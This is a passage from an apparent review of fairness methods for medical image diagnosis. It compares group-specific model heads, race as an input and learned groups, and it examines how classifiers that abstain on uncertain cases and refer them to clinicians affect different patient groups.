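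They report gaps but no results for individual groups, so we can't tell whether any group did worse. For fractures, the overall AUC rose by 1.3 points and the gap narrowed by 5.7, which could mean that the worst-served group gained, the best-served group lost, or both. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compares a newer method with a pooled model, FairAdaBN and FairREAD. It too measures fairness by gaps in AUC and error rates across eight groups.

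Replacing a shared threshold of 0.5 with group thresholds cut FairREAD's error-rate gap from 0.377 to 0.129, but accuracy fell from 87% to 74%. At 0.5, the model classed almost every image as negative, which gives high accuracy when few patients have the disease. The trial is therefore limited evidence about group thresholds, and a fairer test would compare them with a well-chosen shared threshold.

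When the researchers applied the models to MIMIC-CXR, the gaps widened despite the group thresholds. For an enlarged heart, the pooled model's error-rate gap rose from 0.176 to 0.471 and FairREAD's from 0.113 to 0.378. FairAdaBN, which splits more of the network, also became much worse at ranking patients. Its AUC fell from 0.877 to 0.659, while the pooled model's fell only from 0.853 to 0.787. The group-specific settings may reflect features of the original hospital as well as of its patients.

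### Separate heads

*MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022) is the broadest test of group heads. It compares ordinary pooled training with ten alternatives on ten medical imaging datasets, using more than 7,000 trained models. One alternative, domain-independent training, gives each group its own head on a shared backbone. None of the ten was significantly better than the pooled model, either on the original data or on data from elsewhere.

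This result rules out a large and consistent advantage, but not a benefit on particular datasets. *Fair Distillation* (Masroor, Hassan and colleagues, 2024) describes the kind of test that the benchmark recommends, which ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. With 11 methods and the benchmark's 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, a method would need an average rank about 3.4 places better than the pooled model's to count as significantly better. Ranks also ignore the size of a gain. Five of the ten datasets have 550 images or fewer, which leaves little data for each head.

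Masroor and colleagues got better results from group heads. They first trained a shared backbone on all patients, using data augmentation and a loss that gives more weight to difficult cases and worse-served groups. They then froze the backbone and trained a new head, called a teacher, for each sex. Last, they trained a single new head, the student, mainly to imitate the teacher for each patient's sex. The student doesn't need the patient's sex as an input at diagnosis.

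The table shows the AUC at each step.

| Head | HAM10000, women | HAM10000, men | PAPILA, women | PAPILA, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original shared head | 0.928 | 0.929 | 0.947 | 0.919 |
| Teacher trained on women | 0.959 | 0.930 | 0.952 | 0.890 |
| Teacher trained on men | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.903 | 0.984 |
| Student | 0.955 | 0.955 | 0.951 | 0.986 |

Each sex did better with its own teacher than with the original head or the other sex's teacher, so these test results met both preference guarantees of Ustun and colleagues. On HAM10000, women gained 3.1 points and men gained 2.2, whereas Tan and colleagues found that plain group heads slightly lowered the AUC on this dataset.

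Much of the gain on HAM10000 may come from retraining the head. The teacher trained only on men also raised the AUC for women, by 2.0 points. The student, which uses the same weights for everyone, came within half a point of the women's teacher and did slightly better than the men's teacher. One linear head can therefore work for both sexes about as well as two on these features. Separate teachers may still have helped to find that head, but the step-by-step comparison did not include a new shared head trained without them.

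On PAPILA, each teacher did worse than the original head on the other sex, which is a stronger sign that the sexes benefit from different heads. But the student again matched both teachers. These results are very uncertain, because a fifth of the dataset contains only about seven images of men's eyes with glaucoma. Even the HAM10000 test set has only about 53 malignant lesions from women, so an AUC near 0.95 has a standard error of about two points.

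The choice of pooled model matters at least as much as the split. On HAM10000 with sex as the attribute, Masroor and colleagues' ordinary pooled model had an AUC of 0.889 and Tan and colleagues' had 0.841, although both used ResNet-18. This difference is larger than either team's gain from separate heads. The better loss and data augmentation raised the pooled AUC further, to 0.930, before any split. A hospital with a weak pooled model may therefore gain more from improving its training than from splitting the model by group.

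### Race as an input

A developer can also keep a single head and give it the recorded attribute. Belhadj, Park and colleagues (*Positive-Sum Fairness*, 2024) tested this on about 240,000 MIMIC-CXR X-rays from patients in five race groups. They accept a wider gap between groups if overall performance rises and the no-harm condition holds.

The study compared a pooled model with three others. One received race as an input, another was trained to predict race as an extra task, and the last used adversarial training to suppress information about race. The study evaluated the models on four findings: lung lesions, pneumonia, consolidation and fluid around the lungs.

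The model with race as an input had a higher overall AUC than the pooled model but wider gaps between races. For lung lesions, it raised the AUC of every race group. Suppressing race lowered the AUC of at least one group, but a comparison based only on gaps would have favoured it for lung lesions, where it narrowed the gap.

It is unclear why race as an input helped. Belhadj and colleagues describe adding race to the image features just before the final linear layer, where on its own it can only shift a group's scores, not change the group's AUC. The gain within each group must therefore come from better image features or from chance differences between training runs. The backbone might learn better features if it no longer has to encode race itself, but chance is also plausible because there were only 3,403 test images for five groups.

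The model trained to predict race did worse than the pooled model on every finding except pneumonia. As in the tests of FairSDE, clearer group information did not by itself improve diagnosis.

### Splitting the whole model

*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested InD, a method it cites as an example of giving groups different parameters throughout the model. The task was to outline skin lesions in HAM10000, starting from a large pretrained model. The paper measured overlap with the correct outline by the Dice score, where 100 is a perfect match.

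| Model | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.98 | 90.87 | 0.10 |
| InD | 89.61 | 88.19 | 1.42 |
| Pooled, with groups balanced by resampling | 91.60 | 91.43 | 0.17 |

InD did worse for both sexes and widened the gap between them, while resampling slightly improved the result for both. The pooled model already performed almost equally well for men and women, so there was little gap for splitting to reduce. The dataset is therefore a poor test of whether separate networks can help a group for which a pooled model performs badly, such as older patients in the diagnostic task.

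### Learning the groups

Recorded sex, age and race may not be the best way to divide patients. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* trains a network to assign patients to groups based on their features, and trains a separate classifier for each group at the same time. The assignments are probabilities during training, so the method can adjust them gradually as the classifiers improve.

The training objective rewards each classifier for being accurate on its own group and for outperforming the other groups' classifiers there. With two groups, it penalises an error by the assigned classifier by three units and rewards an error by the other classifier on the same patient by one. This encourages the classifiers to specialise, but the objective can also improve, with no benefit to patients, when a classifier gets worse on patients it will never have to diagnose.

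In experiments on synthetic and real data, the method outperformed baselines that had access to the recorded attributes. But training does not enforce the no-harm condition that each group does at least as well as under the pooled model. The derivation of the objective assumes that this condition already holds, so the comparison with the pooled model becomes a constant and is dropped.

The condition also applies to the learned groups, which may cut across sex, age and race. Suppose one learned group contains 900 younger patients and 100 older ones, and the new classifier makes 30 fewer errors on the younger patients but 10 more on the older ones. The group has 20 fewer errors overall, but the error rate among its older patients rises by ten percentage points. A hospital that uses learned groups therefore still needs the recorded attributes to check whether older patients, or any other recorded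 group, are worse off.

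## Whether abstaining by group works on medical images

A split model changes some patients' diagnoses, while an abstaining model can leave its diagnoses as they are and pass the doubtful cases to a clinician. Whether abstaining helps depends on how well the model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and on how well clinicians diagnose the cases it declines.

### When a model should decline

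Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow developed in papers of 1957 and 1970, weighs the risk of a mistake against the cost of declining. Suppose a mistake costs 1, declining costs *c*, and an image indicates disease with probability *p*. The better of the two possible predictions is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*), so the model should decline when

min(*p*, 1 − *p*) > *c*.

With *c* = 0.2, the model abstains whenever the probability of disease is between 20% and 80%. This range changes if some mistakes are worse than others. For example, if a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm and abstaining is 0.4 times as bad as one, the range is 10% to 60%.

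When the probabilities are accurate, this rule minimizes each patient's expected loss, so it needs separate abstention bands for each group only if abstaining causes a greater loss in one group than in another. But a pooled model's probability may be an average over the groups, as the total-probability argument shows, and that average is wrong for both groups.

Costs are hard to state, so developers often fix the coverage instead, meaning the share of cases the model predicts on. For 90% coverage, they usually rank held-out cases by the model's confidence and set the threshold so that the least confident 10% fall below it (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025, *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*).

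With that threshold, a model can decline to diagnose very different shares of two groups. In a hypothetical example, each group has 1,000 patients, and the model is right about 900 in group A and 700 in group B. Its confidence is half the logarithm of the odds it gives its preferred diagnosis. The margin is this confidence when the model is right and its negative when the model is wrong. In each group, the margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The model declines when its preferred diagnosis has a probability below 73%.

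| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 180 | 337 |
| Predicted and right | 783 | 510 |
| Predicted and wrong | 37 | 153 |
| Accuracy on predicted cases | 95% | 77% |

The model declines almost twice as many patients in group B as in group A, and still misdiagnoses nearly a quarter of the group B patients it doesn't decline. It is overconfident in this group: when it gives a diagnosis a probability of 73%, it is right only 63% of the time. If its probabilities were accurate in both groups and its overall accuracy were unchanged, the same threshold would decline 60% of group B and 14% of group A, and accuracy on the remaining cases would be 83% in group B and 95% in group A. Better confidence estimates would therefore reduce errors in group B, but far more of its patients would have to see a clinician.

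### How abstention can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested a single confidence threshold on five datasets: celebrity photographs, bird photographs, online comments, sentence pairs and chest X-rays. In each dataset, a misleading cue usually accompanied the correct label. The researchers defined groups by combining the label with the cue, and the models received no group information.

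As the threshold rose, average accuracy improved on all five datasets, but accuracy for the worst-served group often rose less or fell. For hair colour in the celebrity photographs, that group's accuracy fell as the model declined more cases. For the sentence pairs, cutting coverage to 50% raised the worst-served group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. Results on the other three datasets, including the X-rays, were mixed.

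The X-ray models were trained to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. The researchers strengthened this shortcut by selecting training images so that whether a patient had a support device matched the diagnosis 90% of the time. The worst-served group tended to be patients with fluid but no device, who made up 5,467 of the 112,100 training images. These patients matter most clinically because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. As the model abstained on more cases, accuracy in the worst-served group first rose and then fell.

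Jones, Sagawa and colleagues explain such results through the margins. They prove that if a group's margins are symmetric and meet a technical condition that every bell curve satisfies, the effect of abstaining depends only on the group's starting accuracy. Raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy if the model is right at least half the time, and steadily lowers it if the model is usually wrong. When the model is usually wrong, the curve is centred below zero, so the most confident predictions are the most likely to be mistaken. The worst-served X-ray group started above 50%, but its margins had a long tail of confident errors, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

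Abstention can also raise a group's accuracy while still favouring other groups. The researchers compared models with a baseline that accepts the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions but picks them at random, regardless of group. In the example above, this baseline would give group B an accuracy of 80% instead of 77%. Real models did substantially worse than the baseline for the worst-served group.

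They also prove a condition that a model must meet to match the standard at every threshold, assuming that it is right more than half the time in each group:

*f*(others) / *f*(worst) ≤ error rate(others) / error rate(worst),

where *f* is the density of margins at zero, which measures how common borderline cases are. Group B in the example has three times the error rate of group A, so it would need at least three times as many borderline cases. It has only about twice as many. Its additional errors are mostly too confident for the threshold to catch. On the chest X-rays, the margins of the worst-served group were roughly a shifted copy of the average, and the researchers prove that shifted copies of a bell curve fall short at every threshold.

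The result is indirect evidence about sex, age and race, because these X-ray groups are not demographic and the selection of images exaggerated the shortcut. Still, a demographic shortcut could cause similar harm. If a glaucoma model confidently flags healthy older people because of their age, as the results on PAPILA suggest it might, a confidence threshold will not catch those errors.

As a remedy, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues tested improving the model before letting it abstain. They trained models to minimise the loss of the worst-served group, which requires group labels during training but not afterwards. These models had much smaller gaps between groups before any abstention. Abstention then consistently raised the worst-served group's accuracy, with only a small shortfall against the random standard on the X-rays.

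### Choosing cases group by group

A developer can also write the group into the rule. Schreuder and Chzhen (2021), in *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, fix the coverage in each group and require the same share of positive predictions in every group, counting only cases on which the model predicts. They then derive the rule with the fewest errors. Write *p*(*x*, *a*) for the probability of disease given the image and the group. The best rule declines when

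|*p*(*x*, *a*) − *t*ₐ| ≤ *w*ₐ

and otherwise predicts disease if the probability is above *t*ₐ. Each group has its own threshold *t*ₐ and its own band around it. The fairness requirement alone determines the threshold, while both requirements affect the width *w*ₐ. A developer can add this rule to an existing model, using patients without a recorded diagnosis to find the two numbers for each group.

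Giving each group the same share of positive predictions is a poor goal for diagnosis when a disease is more common in one group. The control over coverage is more useful, because it would let a hospital send more patients from a badly served group to a clinician.

Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers that Abstain without Harm*, start from an existing classifier and decide case by case. An integer program chooses which training cases to decline so that the remaining predictions contain as few errors as possible, within three limits:

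- The share of cases declined in group *a* is at most δₐ.
- The gap between groups in a chosen fairness measure is at most ε.
- The error rate on predicted cases in group *a* is at most (1 + ηₐ)*e*ₐ, where *e*ₐ is the original classifier's error rate.

Setting ηₐ to zero gives a no-harm condition. If the original error rate is 30%, setting ηₐ to 0.1 would tolerate 33%.

Despite the paper's title, the method also reverses some predictions, because abstention alone may not close a large gap within the limits. The program has the correct label of every training case, so it could reverse every wrong prediction and reach perfect accuracy. Targets based on true and false positive rates are therefore always achievable on the training data, even with no abstention. Yin and colleagues call this solution trivial and propose an additional constraint to exclude it. This guarantee covers only the training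 data, so the same targets may not be achievable on new patients.

New cases arrive without a correct label, so the method trains two small neural networks, called surrogates, to imitate the program. One decides whether to decline a case, and the other decides whether to reverse the prediction. The program treats all cases with the same group, label and prediction as interchangeable, so before training, the method reassigns the program's decisions within each such set. It declines the least confident cases and reverses the predictions for the next least confident.

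The surrogates take the case's features and the original classifier's score as inputs. The formal definition lists the sensitive attribute separately from the features, so the surrogates do not receive it, although the program uses it to choose the decisions they imitate. In practice, a table of personal records may have a column for sex or race, and a surrogate can use that column unless the developer removes it.

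Yin and colleagues tested the method on three tabular datasets: Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending) and Law (dropping out of law school). It generally narrowed group gaps more than two earlier methods for fair abstention, with less loss of accuracy. But the no-harm condition did not always hold on new cases. On COMPAS, some settings that aimed for equal shares of positive predictions across groups lowered each group's accuracy by up to about six points.

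Imperfect imitation of the program may explain some of this loss. With abstention limited to 10%, the abstention surrogate for those COMPAS settings matched the program on 90.3% of training cases, but a surrogate that never abstained would match it on at least 90%.

### Whether mixed features defeat abstention

Tan and colleagues claim that mixed features also hamper abstention, but they did not test this. Whether they are right depends on how clearly the image shows the group and on whether the abstention rule receives the recorded attribute.

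If the image identifies the group with certainty, neither an abstention rule nor an ideal split model needs the recorded attribute. Abstention is still useful, because its benefit comes from uncertainty about the diagnosis. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) gives the example of 100 people with identical records, exactly 50 of whom have the outcome. Making the same prediction for all 100 would be wrong for half of them. If they all belong to the same group, declining to predict can help, but splitting the model can't.

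If the features mix the groups, a rule without the attribute can still target one of them, but less precisely. Suppose a hospital wants to send 30% of older patients and 10% of younger patients to a clinician, and has to guess each patient's age group from the image. Under the earlier bell-curve assumption, it can guess the age group in HAM10000 with 73% accuracy. If the wrong guesses are unrelated to how uncertain the diagnosis is, the hospital would refer about 25% of older patients and 15% of younger ones. At the 94% accuracy for sex on MIMIC-CXR, the same plan for men and women would refer about 29% of one sex and 11% of the other.

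This problem doesn't arise when the hospital uses the recorded attribute. It looks up the patient's age and applies the band for that age group, regardless of what can be inferred from the features. Schreuder and Chzhen's rule works this way. Tan and colleagues' claim therefore gives some reason to doubt surrogates like those of Yin and colleagues, but not abstention in general.

Even for the surrogates, the difficulty is limited to one stage, because the integer program uses only each case's group, label and prediction, so the number of pixels or features doesn't affect it. A more practical problem is that a deep network can fit its training images almost perfectly, which would leave the program few errors to work with. Developers would probably have to solve the program on held-out images, and a dataset like HAM10000 has only one or two thousand of those.

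Tan and colleagues also object that abstention needs human involvement and scales poorly, and these objections are stronger. In their pooled model, the two age groups in HAM10000 had AUCs of about 0.75 and 0.88. If half the patients in each group had malignant lesions and scores followed bell curves, the best threshold would give accuracies of 68% and 80%. To raise the lower accuracy to 80% by declining uncertain cases, the model would have to decline about 57% of that group's patients. HAM10000 has far fewer malignant lesions than this assumes, so the exact share would differ, but closing a gap of this size by abstention alone looks likely to mean declining a large share of the group.

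### Evidence from tables and medical images

*FairlyUncertain* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2024) tested ordinary abstention on five tabular classification datasets. Declining the most uncertain cases reduced errors on all five, but its effect on the difference in positive predictions between groups was about as unpredictable as that of declining cases at random. The table shows some of the results for predicting income from US census survey data.

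| Method | Cases predicted | Error rate | Gap in positive predictions | Gap in error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Declining at random | 88% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Declining when uncertain | 83% | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Group thresholds for equal error rates | 100% | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

Group thresholds roughly halved the gap in error rates and lowered accuracy by about one point. Abstention did no better than chance at narrowing that gap. This is a fair test of a single uncertainty threshold, which wasn't designed to balance the groups, but it doesn't cover rules that give each group its own abstention band.

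Recent studies of medical images measure whether models are equally uncertain about different groups. Several use conformal prediction, which gives each patient a set of possible diagnoses, chosen so that the sets contain the right diagnosis at a preset rate, such as 90%. A set with one diagnosis works like an ordinary prediction, while a larger set could prompt a referral.

In *Adaptive Conformal Redistribution for Inter-class Transitional Uncertainty in Medical Image Classification* (2026), the model gave each skin lesion from the ISIC archive a set of possible diagnoses. The sets contained the right diagnosis at similar rates in most subgroups, but their size varied more. Most had one diagnosis, while a noticeable share had two, particularly in some higher-risk subgroups. A model that declined every case with more than one possible diagnosis would therefore refer some subgroups more often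 than others. The study gives no confidence intervals, so some of the variation could be chance.

The group with more uncertain predictions can also change with the task. *Generating crossmodal gene expression from cancer histopathology improves multimodal AI predictions* (2025) examined models that combine microscope images of tumours with gene activity predicted from those images. The models' tumour grades were less certain for men than for women in both the brain and the kidney cancer data. Their survival risk estimates were less certain for women with brain tumours and for men with kidney cancer. A hospital that gave each sex its own abstention band would have to set the bands separately for each task.

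Missing race records are another obstacle. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) compares accuracy and conformal set size by sex and race on microscope slides of lung tumours. In one of its two datasets, 165 of the 941 patients have no recorded race. A rule with a separate abstention band for each race would need a default for these patients.

None of these three studies tests a rule that sends patients from different groups to clinicians at different rates. Yin and colleagues used only tabular data, and Jones, Sagawa and colleagues used one threshold for everyone in their chest X-ray test. These studies therefore leave group-aware abstention by sex, age or race untested on medical images, and the claim that it would fail there is a conjecture. A first test would need no new training. Researchers could take the stored scores, diagnoses and patient records from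 an existing model, set the bands on half of the patients, and measure accuracy and coverage for each group on the other half.

### Who bears the cost of referral

Such a test would still leave out the outcomes of patients for whom the model abstains. In the example of two groups, the model abstained on 337 patients in group B, and it would have been right about 190 of them, or 56%. The group gains only if clinicians are right about more of these patients than the model would have been. If they are right about only half, the number of correct diagnoses in group B falls from 700 to about 679, even though the model's accuracy on the remaining cases rises from 70% to 77%. The no-harm condition of Yin and colleagues would not detect this loss, because it covers only the cases on which the model predicts. For a hospital, the condition should count every patient, including those the clinicians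 diagnose.

Clinicians' average accuracy may not hold for the declined cases, which are likely to be harder than usual. Clinicians may also have to decide these cases unaided, because the form of abstention that *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes hides the model's prediction when it declines. If the model declines a group more often, that group's diagnoses depend more on unaided judgement. This could benefit its patients, or it could harm them if doctors already tend to miss the disease in that group. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that their approach assumes people will handle the declined cases accurately and fairly.

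O'Neill and Costello argue that a model with a confidence threshold declines to predict for small groups more often because it has less evidence about them. In the Adult data, 37% of non-white people share their exact combination of recorded values with at most 24 others, compared with 9% of white people. O'Neill and Costello instead propose a classifier that declines only when the evidence rules out both predictions. It works on categories that many people share, but hardly any two medical images are identical.

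A hospital could limit the burden by requiring similar referral rates in every group. Yin and colleagues prove that adding this requirement to their program can't reduce the errors on predicted cases and may increase them. It would also send fewer patients from the worse-served group to a clinician, although the model is least reliable for that group.

Lenders and colleagues try to make human review more useful with a method that declines predictions that look unfair as well as uncertain ones, and gives the reviewer the reason. It finds rules that link a group to worse outcomes, then compares the person with similar people from a favoured group. This suits decisions about income or jobs, where the recorded values have a plain meaning, but the numbers in an image's feature vector are not interpretable in that way. A difference between two groups' diagnoses may also reflect a real difference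 in disease. A radiologist would probably learn more from knowing which finding had an uncertain prediction, and how often the model has been wrong about that finding in patients of the same age and sex.
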